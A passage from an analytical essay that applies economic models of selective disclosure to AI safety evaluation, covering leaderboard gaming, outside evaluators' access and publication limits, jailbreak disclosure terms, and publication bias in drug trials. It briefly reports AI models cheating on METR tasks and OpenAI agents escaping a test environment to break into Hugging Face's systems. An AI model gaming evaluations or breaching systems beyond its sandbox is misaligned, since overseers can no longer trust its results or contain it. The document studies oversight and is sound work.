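Evidence may also cover several risks separately, as in the two-issue version of Ben-Porath and colleagues' model. Each issue counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the project's value is the sum. The developer can prove the result on each issue with probability *q1*. Ben-Porath and colleagues focus on equilibria in which the developer shows every success it can prove and no failures.

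Silence on an issue then means either a failure or a success without proof. If outsiders expect the project to succeed on that issue with probability *f*, the silence belief is

*x̂* = *f*(1 − *q1*) / (1 − *q1f*).

Suppose *q1* = 0.5 and compare two projects. The first succeeds with probability 0.9 on the easy issue and 0.2 on the hard one. The second succeeds with probability 0.7 on the easy issue and 0.4 on the hard one. Both have an expected number of successes of 1.1. If outsiders expect the second project, the silence belief is 0.54 on the easy issue and 0.25 on the hard one, so proof of success raises their belief by 0.46 on the easy issue and 0.75 on the hard one.

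A developer that moves from the first project to the second loses 0.2 of a success on the easy issue and gains 0.2 on the hard one. It can prove half of these successes, so with α = 0 it loses 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.046 and gains 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.075. If outsiders expect the first project instead, the gain exceeds the loss by even more. By Theorem 8, whenever two projects have equal totals and the same issue is harder under both, a developer with α below 1 chooses the one that does better on the harder issue. Ben-Porath and colleagues call this "hitting for the fences", after the baseball player who always tries for a home run.

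The theorem assumes equal totals, but with these payoffs the developer will also accept a project with a lower total. If the second project's chance on the hard issue falls from 0.4 to 0.38, its total is 1.08. When outsiders expect this project, a developer with α = 0 gets 1.08 by staying with it and about 1.06 by switching to the first, so it stays even though the first project is better. It would still stay if the chance fell to 0.32, which would lower the total to 1.02. A developer with α above about 0.53 would already switch at 0.38.

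When neither issue is always the harder one, the developer may choose the less risky project. Suppose one project has a 0.8 chance of success on the first issue and 0.3 on the second, while the other has chances of 0.5 and 0.6. The second project is strongly riskier, so under the conditions of Theorem 1 the developer would never choose the first. Here it randomises, choosing the first project with probability 1/6. If it always chose the second project, outsiders would come to regard success on the first issue as rarer, and the developer would want to pursue that instead.

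In AI safety, the easy problem might be refusing obviously harmful requests, and the hard one resisting skilled attackers. Readers expect a leading AI model to refuse an obvious request for help with a crime, so a developer gains little by proving that it does. A developer might therefore neglect routine reliability to work on a problem that would impress people. This is not always bad, because the hard problem may also be the more dangerous one, whereas the theoretical model assumes that solving either is equally valuable.

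The model also gives both issues the same chance of evidence, which is probably wrong for AI, because evidence about biological weapons or misalignment is scarcer than evidence about everyday refusals. If the evidence probability falls to 0.1 on the hard issue and stays at 0.5 on the easy one, the developer's preference reverses, and with α = 0 it chooses the project with chances of 0.9 and 0.2. Progress on the hard issue would still impress outsiders, but the developer could prove it so rarely that it does better working on the easy one. The bias could therefore favour either kind of work, depending on how much harder it is to prove success than to achieve it.

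### Choosing the test

Developers also choose how to test what they have built. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) studies a seller who privately picks a test and, if it produces a verifiable result, decides whether to show it. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if the seller shows the result.

Each test has its own silence belief, which is the value buyers would expect from a silent seller if they knew which test it had taken. DeMarzo and colleagues prove that the seller chooses the test with the *lowest* silence belief, a result they call the minimum principle. The logic is the same as for the secret gamble. In the earlier example with outcomes spread evenly from 0 to 100, a test that yields a result half the time has a silence belief of 41, and a more reliable test that yields a result three-quarters of the time has a silence belief of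 33. If buyers expect the less reliable test, a seller who secretly takes the more reliable one gets more chances to show good news, and buyers still expect 41 when it shows nothing. The seller's average payoff rises from 50 to 54. Buyers foresee this, so in equilibrium they expect the more reliable test and the seller takes it, for an average payoff of 50.

Sellers also prefer more informative tests, for much the same reason. DeMarzo and colleagues point out that the preference for riskier projects with the same average can be seen as a special case of this result, because an informative test spreads out what buyers may believe. The preference is useful when sellers choose between tests, since a more informative test does not make the product worse.

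The seller gains only from information that separates it from silent sellers. With the more reliable test, it gains as much, on average, from stating only that the outcome is above 33 as from giving an exact score. If a pass/fail test is cheaper or more likely to yield a result, sellers will use one, and they will set the pass mark too low. A system with an outcome of 34 will pass along with one at 95, although it is much closer to the silent group's average of 33. In this example, the most informative pass mark for buyers is about 58. Raising the mark from 33 to 58 means that buyers' beliefs account for 46% of the variation in outcomes, up from 33%.

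Shishkin (2023), in *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, also finds that senders choose pass/fail tests when testing is unreliable. As reliability increases, the pass mark either consistently rises or consistently falls, depending on whether the receiver can watch the testing.

A finding that an AI model falls below a danger threshold is a pass/fail result, and the developer usually sets the threshold. If the theory carries over, outsiders should expect developers to test fairly reliably for whatever they hope to show, but to choose lenient thresholds. However, in one extension of the theory, sellers who already have good news about their product may choose harder tests to stand out. A developer that publishes its results on a test that many models fail may therefore reveal its confidence in its model as well as the model's score.

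### Hidden tests and chosen ignorance

*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows that outsiders are not always better off when they can watch every test. In the paper's model, a regulator decides whether a product stays on the market, using tests that a company runs. Both want the product withdrawn if it is certainly unsafe, but the regulator needs more confidence in its safety than the company does to keep it on the market.

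For example, suppose there is only one test and a product is safe with probability 80%. The regulator wants to keep it on sale if it is at least 70% likely to be safe, while the company would accept 30%. The test reveals the truth for three-quarters of safe products and half of unsafe ones, and is otherwise inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the product is 67% likely to be safe, so the regulator would withdraw it but the company would rather keep it on sale. If the regulator can watch the testing, the company does better not to test, and an unsafe product stays on sale with probability 20%.

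If testing is hidden, the company can test the product and report only a finding that it is unsafe. If the company reports nothing, the regulator infers that the product is 89% likely to be safe and lets it stay on sale. The chance that an unsafe product stays on sale falls to 10%, and both sides are better off.

Hidden testing loses this advantage when the company and the regulator nearly agree. If the company's standard is 65%, it runs the test even when the regulator is watching. Hiding the test then only lets the company conceal inconclusive results that would have made the regulator prefer to withdraw the product. Herresthal assumes in this comparison that the two sides settle on the company's preferred equilibrium under hidden testing.

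Herresthal had products such as medicines in mind, but AI developers might also run fewer tests if they had to publish every result. The argument for letting them keep results private depends on their withdrawing a system when a private test shows real danger. A developer in a race, or one whose losses in a disaster are capped, might instead keep the system running and not disclose the result.

In Escudé's model, the developer has finer control over what it learns. Suppose a system is safe with probability 60%, and customers will buy it only if they are at least 80% sure that it is safe. If the developer can prove whatever it finds, it can design an investigation that leaves customers exactly 80% sure three-quarters of the time and certain that the system is unsafe the rest of the time. The developer reveals everything it learned, but because it chose not to investigate further, customers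 buy an unsafe system 15% of the time.

Escudé finds that the best rule for the receiver treats conclusive good news as credible and everything else as unverifiable. Under this rule, being 80% confident that a system is safe doesn't help the developer, because it can't prove that confidence to the receiver. The developer therefore finds out whether its system is safe and sells it only if it is, which happens 60% of the time.

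This supports strict standards of proof, provided that a developer can meet them. Nobody can currently prove conclusively that a frontier model has no dangerous tendencies. If a developer cannot prove anything more favorable than what outsiders already believe, there is an equilibrium in which it neither investigates nor reveals anything, and no other equilibrium is better for the developer. A rule that is ideal for a simple product could therefore discourage research into the most serious risks of AI.

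### Publishing the best of several scores

A developer can also run one test many times, or on many versions of a model, and publish the best score. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this kind of selection from concealment, and its experiment confirmed the main qualitative predictions of the theory it tested.

Suppose a model's true score on a safety test is 60, and each run adds a random error with a standard deviation of 5, so that about two-thirds of runs score between 55 and 65. With normally distributed errors, the best score is on average:

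| Number of runs | Average best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 62.8 |
| 5 | 65.8 |
| 10 | 67.7 |
| 20 | 69.3 |
| 50 | 71.2 |

Running a test fifty times and reporting the best score tends to raise the score without making the model any safer. Readers who know how many runs there were can subtract the expected inflation, but a reader who sees only a score of 68 can't tell whether the model usually scores 68 or usually scores 60 and got lucky once. Most of the inflation comes from the first few runs, so a developer could mislead people just by rerunning a test after a disappointing result and stopping once the result looks right.

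The best-documented dispute over this practice in AI concerns Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The leaderboard measures users' preferences, not safety. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested several private versions of a model and did not have to publish all the scores. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

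Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model to a leaderboard to see how much scores vary by chance. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Their simulations suggested larger gains from submitting more versions, but the paper gives inconsistent estimates of about 100 points from ten versions and about 50 from twenty. They acknowledged that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

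Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulation used an arbitrary amount of variation. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new users voted. It also denied favouring large companies, saying that any developer could test as many versions as its capacity allowed and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

Arena also objected that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference between their scores was within statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes the better score is exploiting that noise. The point about new votes is a much better reply, because a version's luck in the votes before it was chosen has no effect on later ones. Picking the best of several *different* versions can also produce a better model, which is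 a legitimate use of a test.

Private testing also benefits developers by giving them more data about what the test rewards. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The training did little to improve its performance on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions judged by an AI, so the result does not show what would happen on the live leaderboard. Even so, the experiment shows how a developer could change the model itself to produce more favorable evidence, and collecting new votes would not correct for that.

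Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, the score of a model tested before release stays "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. A developer that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But developers may still test several versions and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to cap the number of versions, perhaps at three. Arena has made neither change, so readers still can't see how many versions a developer tested to get a score, though the new votes make this less important than it was.

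Developers' own safety evaluations usually have no equivalent of the new votes, because nobody may ever repeat a test under the same conditions.

### Choosing how to score

Even a single set of runs can give very different results. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes about half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which Sol had cheated.

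There are arguments for more than one scoring rule. A model that steals the answer has not shown it can do the task, which is a reason to count the run as a failure. But it might have been able to do the task without cheating, so counting every such run as a failure could understate its ability. METR published all three figures.

A developer working in private could have picked one rule after seeing the results and published a single number without lying. A company trying to impress customers would be tempted to publish 270 hours. If its safety framework required costly safeguards above, say, 40 hours, it would have a reason to publish 11.3 hours instead.

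## When someone else can reveal bad results

A developer can hide a bad result only while nobody else can prove it. In the model of Ben-Porath and colleagues, a challenger may be able to prove it. Their examples of challengers include a candidate running against an incumbent politician and a manager who wants to take over a colleague's project. The challenger shows proof of any outcome below the silence belief and hides proof of anything better, which is the reverse of what the developer does.

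### A challenger on its own

If only the challenger can have evidence (*q1* = 0), it reveals any proof of a bad outcome but withholds proof of a good one. A good outcome then does little to improve the developer's reputation before the truth appears, so the developer tends to favor projects whose outcomes vary little, even if they are worse on average.

Suppose a developer cares only about what outsiders believe (α = 0) and faces a challenger that always has evidence. One project yields 1 for certain, and the other yields 0 or 100 with equal chances. If outsiders expect the developer to choose the certain project, they believe the result is 1 when they see no evidence. If the developer secretly switched to the gamble and got 100, the challenger would hide the evidence and the developer's payoff would stay at 1. If the gamble yielded 0, the challenger would reveal it and the payoff would fall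 to 0. The gamble would therefore give the developer an average payoff of 0.5, so it stays with the certain project, even though the gamble's average result is fifty times as high.

The same two projects also have a good equilibrium. If outsiders expect the gamble, they take silence to mean 100, because the challenger would have shown them a 0. The developer then averages 50 and has no reason to switch. But the model doesn't guarantee that outsiders will expect the gamble, and caring about the truth only partly solves this problem. If outsiders expect a sure project that yields 20, a developer with α = 0.2 would get 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 10 = 18 by switching to the gamble, so it can still get stuck with the sure 20.

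Theorem 3 is the mirror image of Theorem 1. If all projects have the same worst and best outcomes, only the challenger may have evidence, and α is below 1, the developer never chooses a project that is strongly riskier than another available one. It will also accept a lower average outcome to reduce risk. The bold training plan from the earlier example averaged 4, while a cautious plan that yields 0, 3.7 or 8 with chances of 10%, 80% and 10% averages 3.76. With α = 0.25 and *q2* = 1/3, the developer chooses the cautious plan in the only equilibrium. When only the developer could have evidence, with the same probability, it chose the bold plan over a cautious one that was better.

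The possible losses are larger than before. By Theorem 4, the developer's payoff is at least

α / [α + (1 − α)*q2*]

times the first-best average when no outcome is below zero. With α = 0.25 and *q2* = 1/3, that is half, compared with three-quarters when only the developer has evidence. With α = 0, the developer is not guaranteed any positive share.

Too much caution would often be a minor mistake when the systems are dangerous, but a developer in the model avoids options with widely varying results rather than harmful ones. It might drop a promising new safety method because critics could expose a failure, and keep a mediocre method with predictable results.

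### When both sides have evidence

If both sides may have evidence, the developer reveals outcomes above the silence belief when it has proof, and the challenger reveals outcomes below that belief when it has proof. Each point by which the outcome exceeds the silence belief therefore raises the developer's expected payoff by α + (1 − α)*q1*, and each point by which it falls short lowers the payoff by α + (1 − α)*q2*. A developer prefers a wider spread of outcomes if it gains more from a good surprise than it loses from an equally large bad one, and a narrower spread if it loses more.

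When *q1* equals *q2*, the gain and the loss are the same, so only the average outcome matters and the developer chooses the first-best project. Ben-Porath and colleagues derive this as a corollary of Theorem 5. The only exception is when α, *q1* and *q2* are all zero.

Theorem 5 shows that any game with both a developer and a challenger has the same equilibria as a game in which only one of them can have evidence. If the developer is at least as likely as the challenger to have evidence, the equivalent game has no challenger, the weight on the true outcome is α + (1 − α)*q2*, and the developer has evidence with probability (*q1* − *q2*)/(1 − *q2*). With α = 0.2, *q1* = 0.6 and *q2* = 0.2, the weight is 0.36 and the probability is 0.5. The challenger makes the developer behave as though it cared more about the truth and were less likely to have evidence. If the challenger is more likely to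 have evidence, the same formulas apply with *q1* and *q2* swapped, and only the challenger can have evidence in the equivalent game.

In the table, α stays at 0.2 and *q1* at 0.6 while the challenger's strength varies. The floor is again a share of the first-best average.

| Challenger's evidence probability (*q2*) | Gain per point above silence belief | Loss per point below it | Floor | Developer's bias |
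|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.78 | Towards risk |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.81 | Towards risk |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.86 | Towards risk |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 1 | None |
| 0.9 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.74 | Towards caution |

A weak challenger hardly raises this worst-case floor, but it can still change particular choices. Suppose a developer that cares only about beliefs can choose between a sure 4 and a gamble on 0 or 6. It no longer gains from secretly switching to the gamble once *q2* is at least half of *q1*, because a revealed 0 lowers its payoff by 4 points and a revealed 6 raises it by only 2.

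A weak challenger can also matter a great deal when the harm falls mainly on other people. In the earlier example of a bolder project that yields 5 or, in a disaster, −96, a developer who could lose at most 10 would secretly choose the bolder project whenever the chance of disaster was below 12.5%. Adding a challenger with a one-in-ten chance of having proof lowers that limit to about 4%, because outsiders who see the proof judge the developer by the full harm.

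Theorem 5 holds even if the developer and the challenger tend to have evidence at the same time. This is useful for AI because outside evaluators get much of their evidence from the developer. But the theorem requires that the challenger's chance of having evidence not depend on how the project turned out. If a developer admits testers mainly when it expects good results, a challenger might be able to prove 60% of good outcomes and 10% of bad ones. Only the 10% chance of exposing a bad outcome would restrain the developer, since the challenger has no reason to reveal good ones.

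### Who might play the challenger for AI

Several kinds of people and organisations can reveal bad news about an AI developer. They differ in what they can see, whether they can publish it and why they would want to.

| Party | Access | Right to publish | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government institutes | By voluntary agreement with the developer | Depends on the agreement | Security and public safety |
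| Evaluators the developer pays | By contract | Depends on the contract | Professional reputation, but also further contracts |
| Nonprofit evaluators | Negotiated, from an API to near-employee access | From none without approval to nearly full | Safety, but also continued access |
| Independent researchers | Usually the public product | Full, unless they sign it away | Safety, credit or a reward |
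| Rival developers | Usually the public product | Full | Winning customers |
| Journalists | Public documents and private sources | Full, within the law | Readers and the public interest |
| Whistleblowers | Whatever they see at work | Limited by contracts and law | Conscience or grievance, against pay and loyalty |

Rival developers have the motive closest to the challenger's, but they see little of each other's internal evidence. Their own models may also have the flaw they would like to expose, since some jailbreaks work on several companies' models.

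A whistleblowing employee may see exactly what the developer sees, which would bring *q2* close to *q1* if employees could speak without penalty. They have not always been able to. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that the company had removed clauses that required employees to stay silent and allowed the company to revoke stock options they had already received, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*.

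Journalists can sometimes use public documents to expose a developer's lapses. In May 2025, Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* compared the release of Claude Opus 4 with Anthropic's 2023 promise to define its fourth level of safety protections by the time a model reached the third. Anthropic released Opus 4 under the third level without the detailed definition it had promised. It replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy and that its current policy did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. This kind of scrutiny works much better for public promises than for unpublished test results.

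Government testers can test more thoroughly when a developer lets them. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and later attacked the released version. It found two new security flaws and combined them with a method of hijacking the agent. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI had good reason to want these flaws found, and it presented the episode as a success of the partnership. Such an agreement would face a harder test if the testers found that a model was too dangerous to release.

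For most of these parties, the developer partly sets *q2* by deciding who gets access, when, and to what. In the model, a developer that could publicly commit to admitting an equally well-informed challenger should want to, because it would then be guaranteed the first-best payoff. This incentive is weaker if many outsiders infer nothing from silence, and it disappears if the developer can announce generous access and quietly narrow it later.

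### Evaluators who are not opponents

Evaluators also lack the challenger's incentive to reveal bad results. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the purpose of third-party assessments is to confirm safety claims or add evidence to them. It also says they protect against blind spots, but an evaluator that depends on the developer's goodwill has some reason to focus on confirming the claims.

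NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* quotes METR's disclosure that its access to unreleased models and free computing power "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies." METR otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees, but it shares a research centre with some of their staff, and some people on its projects have close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies.

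METR has nevertheless published unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, it reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and said it did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people struggle to give calibrated answers to similar questions.

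Even a perfectly honest evaluator differs from a challenger, as a small extension of the model shows. Suppose the developer and an evaluator each have evidence 60% of the time, independently, and the evaluator publishes everything it has. A good outcome becomes public 84% of the time, because either of them will reveal it if they have proof, but a bad one becomes public only 60% of the time, because only the evaluator will reveal it. The developer therefore still prefers spread, though less than without the evaluator. With α = 0.2, the evaluator raises the floor from 0.78 to 0.92, whereas a hostile challenger with the same evidence would raise it to 1.

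The 24-point difference is the chance that the developer has evidence that the evaluator lacks. An honest evaluator therefore removes the bias towards risk completely if it sees everything the developer sees, however often the developer has evidence. This is a good argument for giving evaluators deep access. An evaluator who is not trying to embarrass the developer needs to see more than an opponent would.

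### Little time and signed silence

Outside evaluators often had little time to test models in 2026. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate GPT-6 Astra before its release. According to NPR, SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

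Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. If an evaluator refuses a developer's terms, the developer can replace it, leaving the evaluator with nothing to test. Short deadlines may not reflect bad faith, since a company in a race is rushing its own staff too. Whatever the reason for the deadline, a test that ends before it finds anything lowers *q2*.

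Researchers can look for flaws in released models without the developer's permission, but they may have to agree to confidentiality in order to report what they find. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, reported that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. To report a jailbreak related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a researcher had to be accepted into a reward programme, sign a confidentiality agreement and accept a grading scheme they could not see. Anthropic's terms forbade participants from disclosing even resolved flaws without its express consent, and OpenAI's confidentiality terms covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications.

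Some secrecy is justified because a jailbreak that extracts instructions for a weapon is dangerous until the developer fixes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave agree that researchers should keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, but they object to secrecy with no end date. In cybersecurity, researchers have traditionally waited a few months for a company to fix a flaw and then published. The developers' terms could also prevent a researcher from warning a government, or another company whose model has the same weakness.

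A developer that grades the severity of its own flaws has a reason to grade leniently, and it may prefer not to look for them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to this silence, because a record that a developer knew of a danger could help someone prove negligence. Both have a stake in the subject, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

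Anthropic's newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks shows that terms looser than those of its weapons programme are workable. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic set up the programme after the US government had suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the looser terms to outside pressure.

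### What companies do with the findings

Publishing bad results may have little effect. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) examined 449 evaluation reports from government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, dating from March 2023 to August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 distinct findings, of which the study classified 211 as adverse findings about identifiable models or developers that might pose a credible hazard by the standards of developers' own safety frameworks.

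Of the 211 adverse findings, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), the study found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and explicitly attributed it to the finding. Policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

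The 86% may include flaws that companies fixed quietly or fixed while crediting their own staff, so it does not measure how many problems they ignored. A company worried about lawsuits might prefer either approach, and outsiders cannot tell these cases from neglect. The study also counts repairs, whereas the challenger in the model works by lowering outsiders' opinions. A finding might drive away a developer's customers without leading to a documented fix. But if a published finding changes nobody's opinion and nobody requires a repair, it does not restrain the developer's next choice of project.

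### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded assessment aims to let evaluators see most of what the developer sees. Charnock and colleagues define it as giving independent evaluators employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, typically in its offices. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production. Embedded evaluators can examine how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, which they couldn't learn by testing the public product.

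The two early trials, at Anthropic and OpenAI, had serious limits. The OpenAI trial followed an incident in which the company's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The evaluators could not query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

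On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" (Engadget, *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*). He committed Anthropic to doing so regardless of what other companies did. Altman then promised independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI.

Six days later Anthropic named the consulting company Accenture as its first partner. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are not yet any standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, nor a settled way to fund them. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic would pay Accenture directly for now but thought the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

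The same day, more than 100 researchers published a letter asking that embedded evaluators have no other significant business with the companies they assess and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture does not meet the first condition. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025.

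Anthropic's arrangement with METR is much stronger. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported on October 15 that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

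OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether safeguards would detect it. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

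Critics said that this fell short of Altman's promise. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and no evaluator can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI conceded the scope would be narrower than METR had proposed. The magazine disclosed that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the limits it describes come largely from the announcements.

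In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators and OpenAI's voluntary action, while agreeing that the terms fell short of employee-level access. That seems fair, since six Apollo staff working inside OpenAI for four months will probably learn far more than testers with four days and an API. But OpenAI chooses the interviewees, so it may have evidence that its evaluators will never hear about, which is the gap that matters when an evaluator is honest.

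### Who can block a finding

Evaluators' findings restrain a developer only if they can reach outsiders. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, fearing leaks of trade secrets, had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. The resulting terms vary widely, even within one company.

| Arrangement | Developer's control over publication |
|---|---|
| Rewards for weapons-related jailbreaks at OpenAI and Anthropic | Researchers need the company's consent to disclose anything |
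| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| SecureBio's review of part of Anthropic's August risk report | Anthropic has to approve publication |
| Apollo Research inside OpenAI | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR inside Anthropic | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrowly defined redactions |

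An evaluator can also combine evidence from several companies so that no single company controls the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered risks across the industry, and the participating companies had no right to approve it. METR called this a meaningful improvement but said it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability.

Under the newer terms, METR may publicly question Anthropic's redactions without revealing the redacted text, and Apollo may explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions. These permissions could matter nearly as much as the right to publish. Once an evaluator reports that a developer withheld evidence material to a conclusion, the developer can no longer appear to have no such evidence. Sceptical readers can then assume the worst, unless the redaction might protect a trade secret.

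OpenAI can more easily keep Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversations with employees. Apollo can publish this information only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but if nobody wrote a decision down, Apollo may be unable to establish an employee's account of it without OpenAI's confirmation.

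Charnock and colleagues set out four options for publication: nothing, a statement that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. They recommend detailed reports at least every quarter. The evaluator would control the text, and the developer could make only narrow redactions. The developer would then publish which recommendations it intends to adopt and report on its progress. The Belfer study mostly failed to find documented responses of this kind.

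A quarterly report would be too slow for a danger that needs attention the same week. Charnock and colleagues propose making a senior employee accountable for the findings and sending serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body. They think evaluators should also, as the practice matures, report particularly serious concerns to a government body when the company's own procedures have failed.

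## Evidence on selective disclosure and risk-taking

The economic models predict that people who control evidence will withhold bad results and will choose riskier projects because they can withhold them. Evidence that people withhold results does not show that they take more risks. A drug company might hide every failed trial and still develop the same drugs it would if it had to publish everything.

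### Trials that never reached the journals

To measure how much bad news people withhold, researchers need a complete record to compare with the published one. Medicine has some of these records because a company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the results of all its mid- and late-stage trials. The FDA also receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so a company can't hide a trial from the agency or quietly change what the trial was meant to measure.

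*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) searched the medical literature for articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients.

| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published as the FDA saw it | Published as positive instead | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
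| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

In the journals, 94% of the trials appeared to have succeeded, but the FDA's figure was 51%. The published articles also made the drugs look 32% more effective overall than the FDA's data did.

Of the 23 unpublished trials, 22 had negative or questionable results. A doctor who knew about a trial but found no article on it should therefore have assumed that it had failed, but a doctor who had never heard of the trial would not have noticed that an article was missing.

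Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies and researchers had failed to submit the missing trials or whether journals had rejected them. An AI developer publishes its own system card, so rejection by a journal cannot explain an omission from it.

Reporting later improved. A follow-up by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) examined 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones. That is 47% of the negative trials, compared with 11% for the older drugs on the follow-up's slightly different count. New rules on registering trials and posting results had come in by then, and Turner and colleagues think these played a major role, although lawsuits and bad publicity might have had a similar effect without them. The sample covers only four drugs, and one of them, vilazodone,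 accounted for five of the six unpublished trials, so a single publication strategy could explain most of the remaining gap between positive and negative trials.

Some of the bias came from how researchers presented results. Two failed trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, appeared only in a combined article that reported a positive result. Its authors had departed from the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and did not mention the separate failures until the fifth page of the results. When Turner and colleagues combined the two trials using the FDA's figures, the drug was not significantly better than a placebo.

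*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* combined the 74 older trials with 31 newer ones and tracked the 52 that the FDA considered negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of these, but 10 appeared as positive and another 5 had abstracts that still concluded the treatment worked. A reader of abstracts would therefore have recognised only 10 of the 52 trials as failures.

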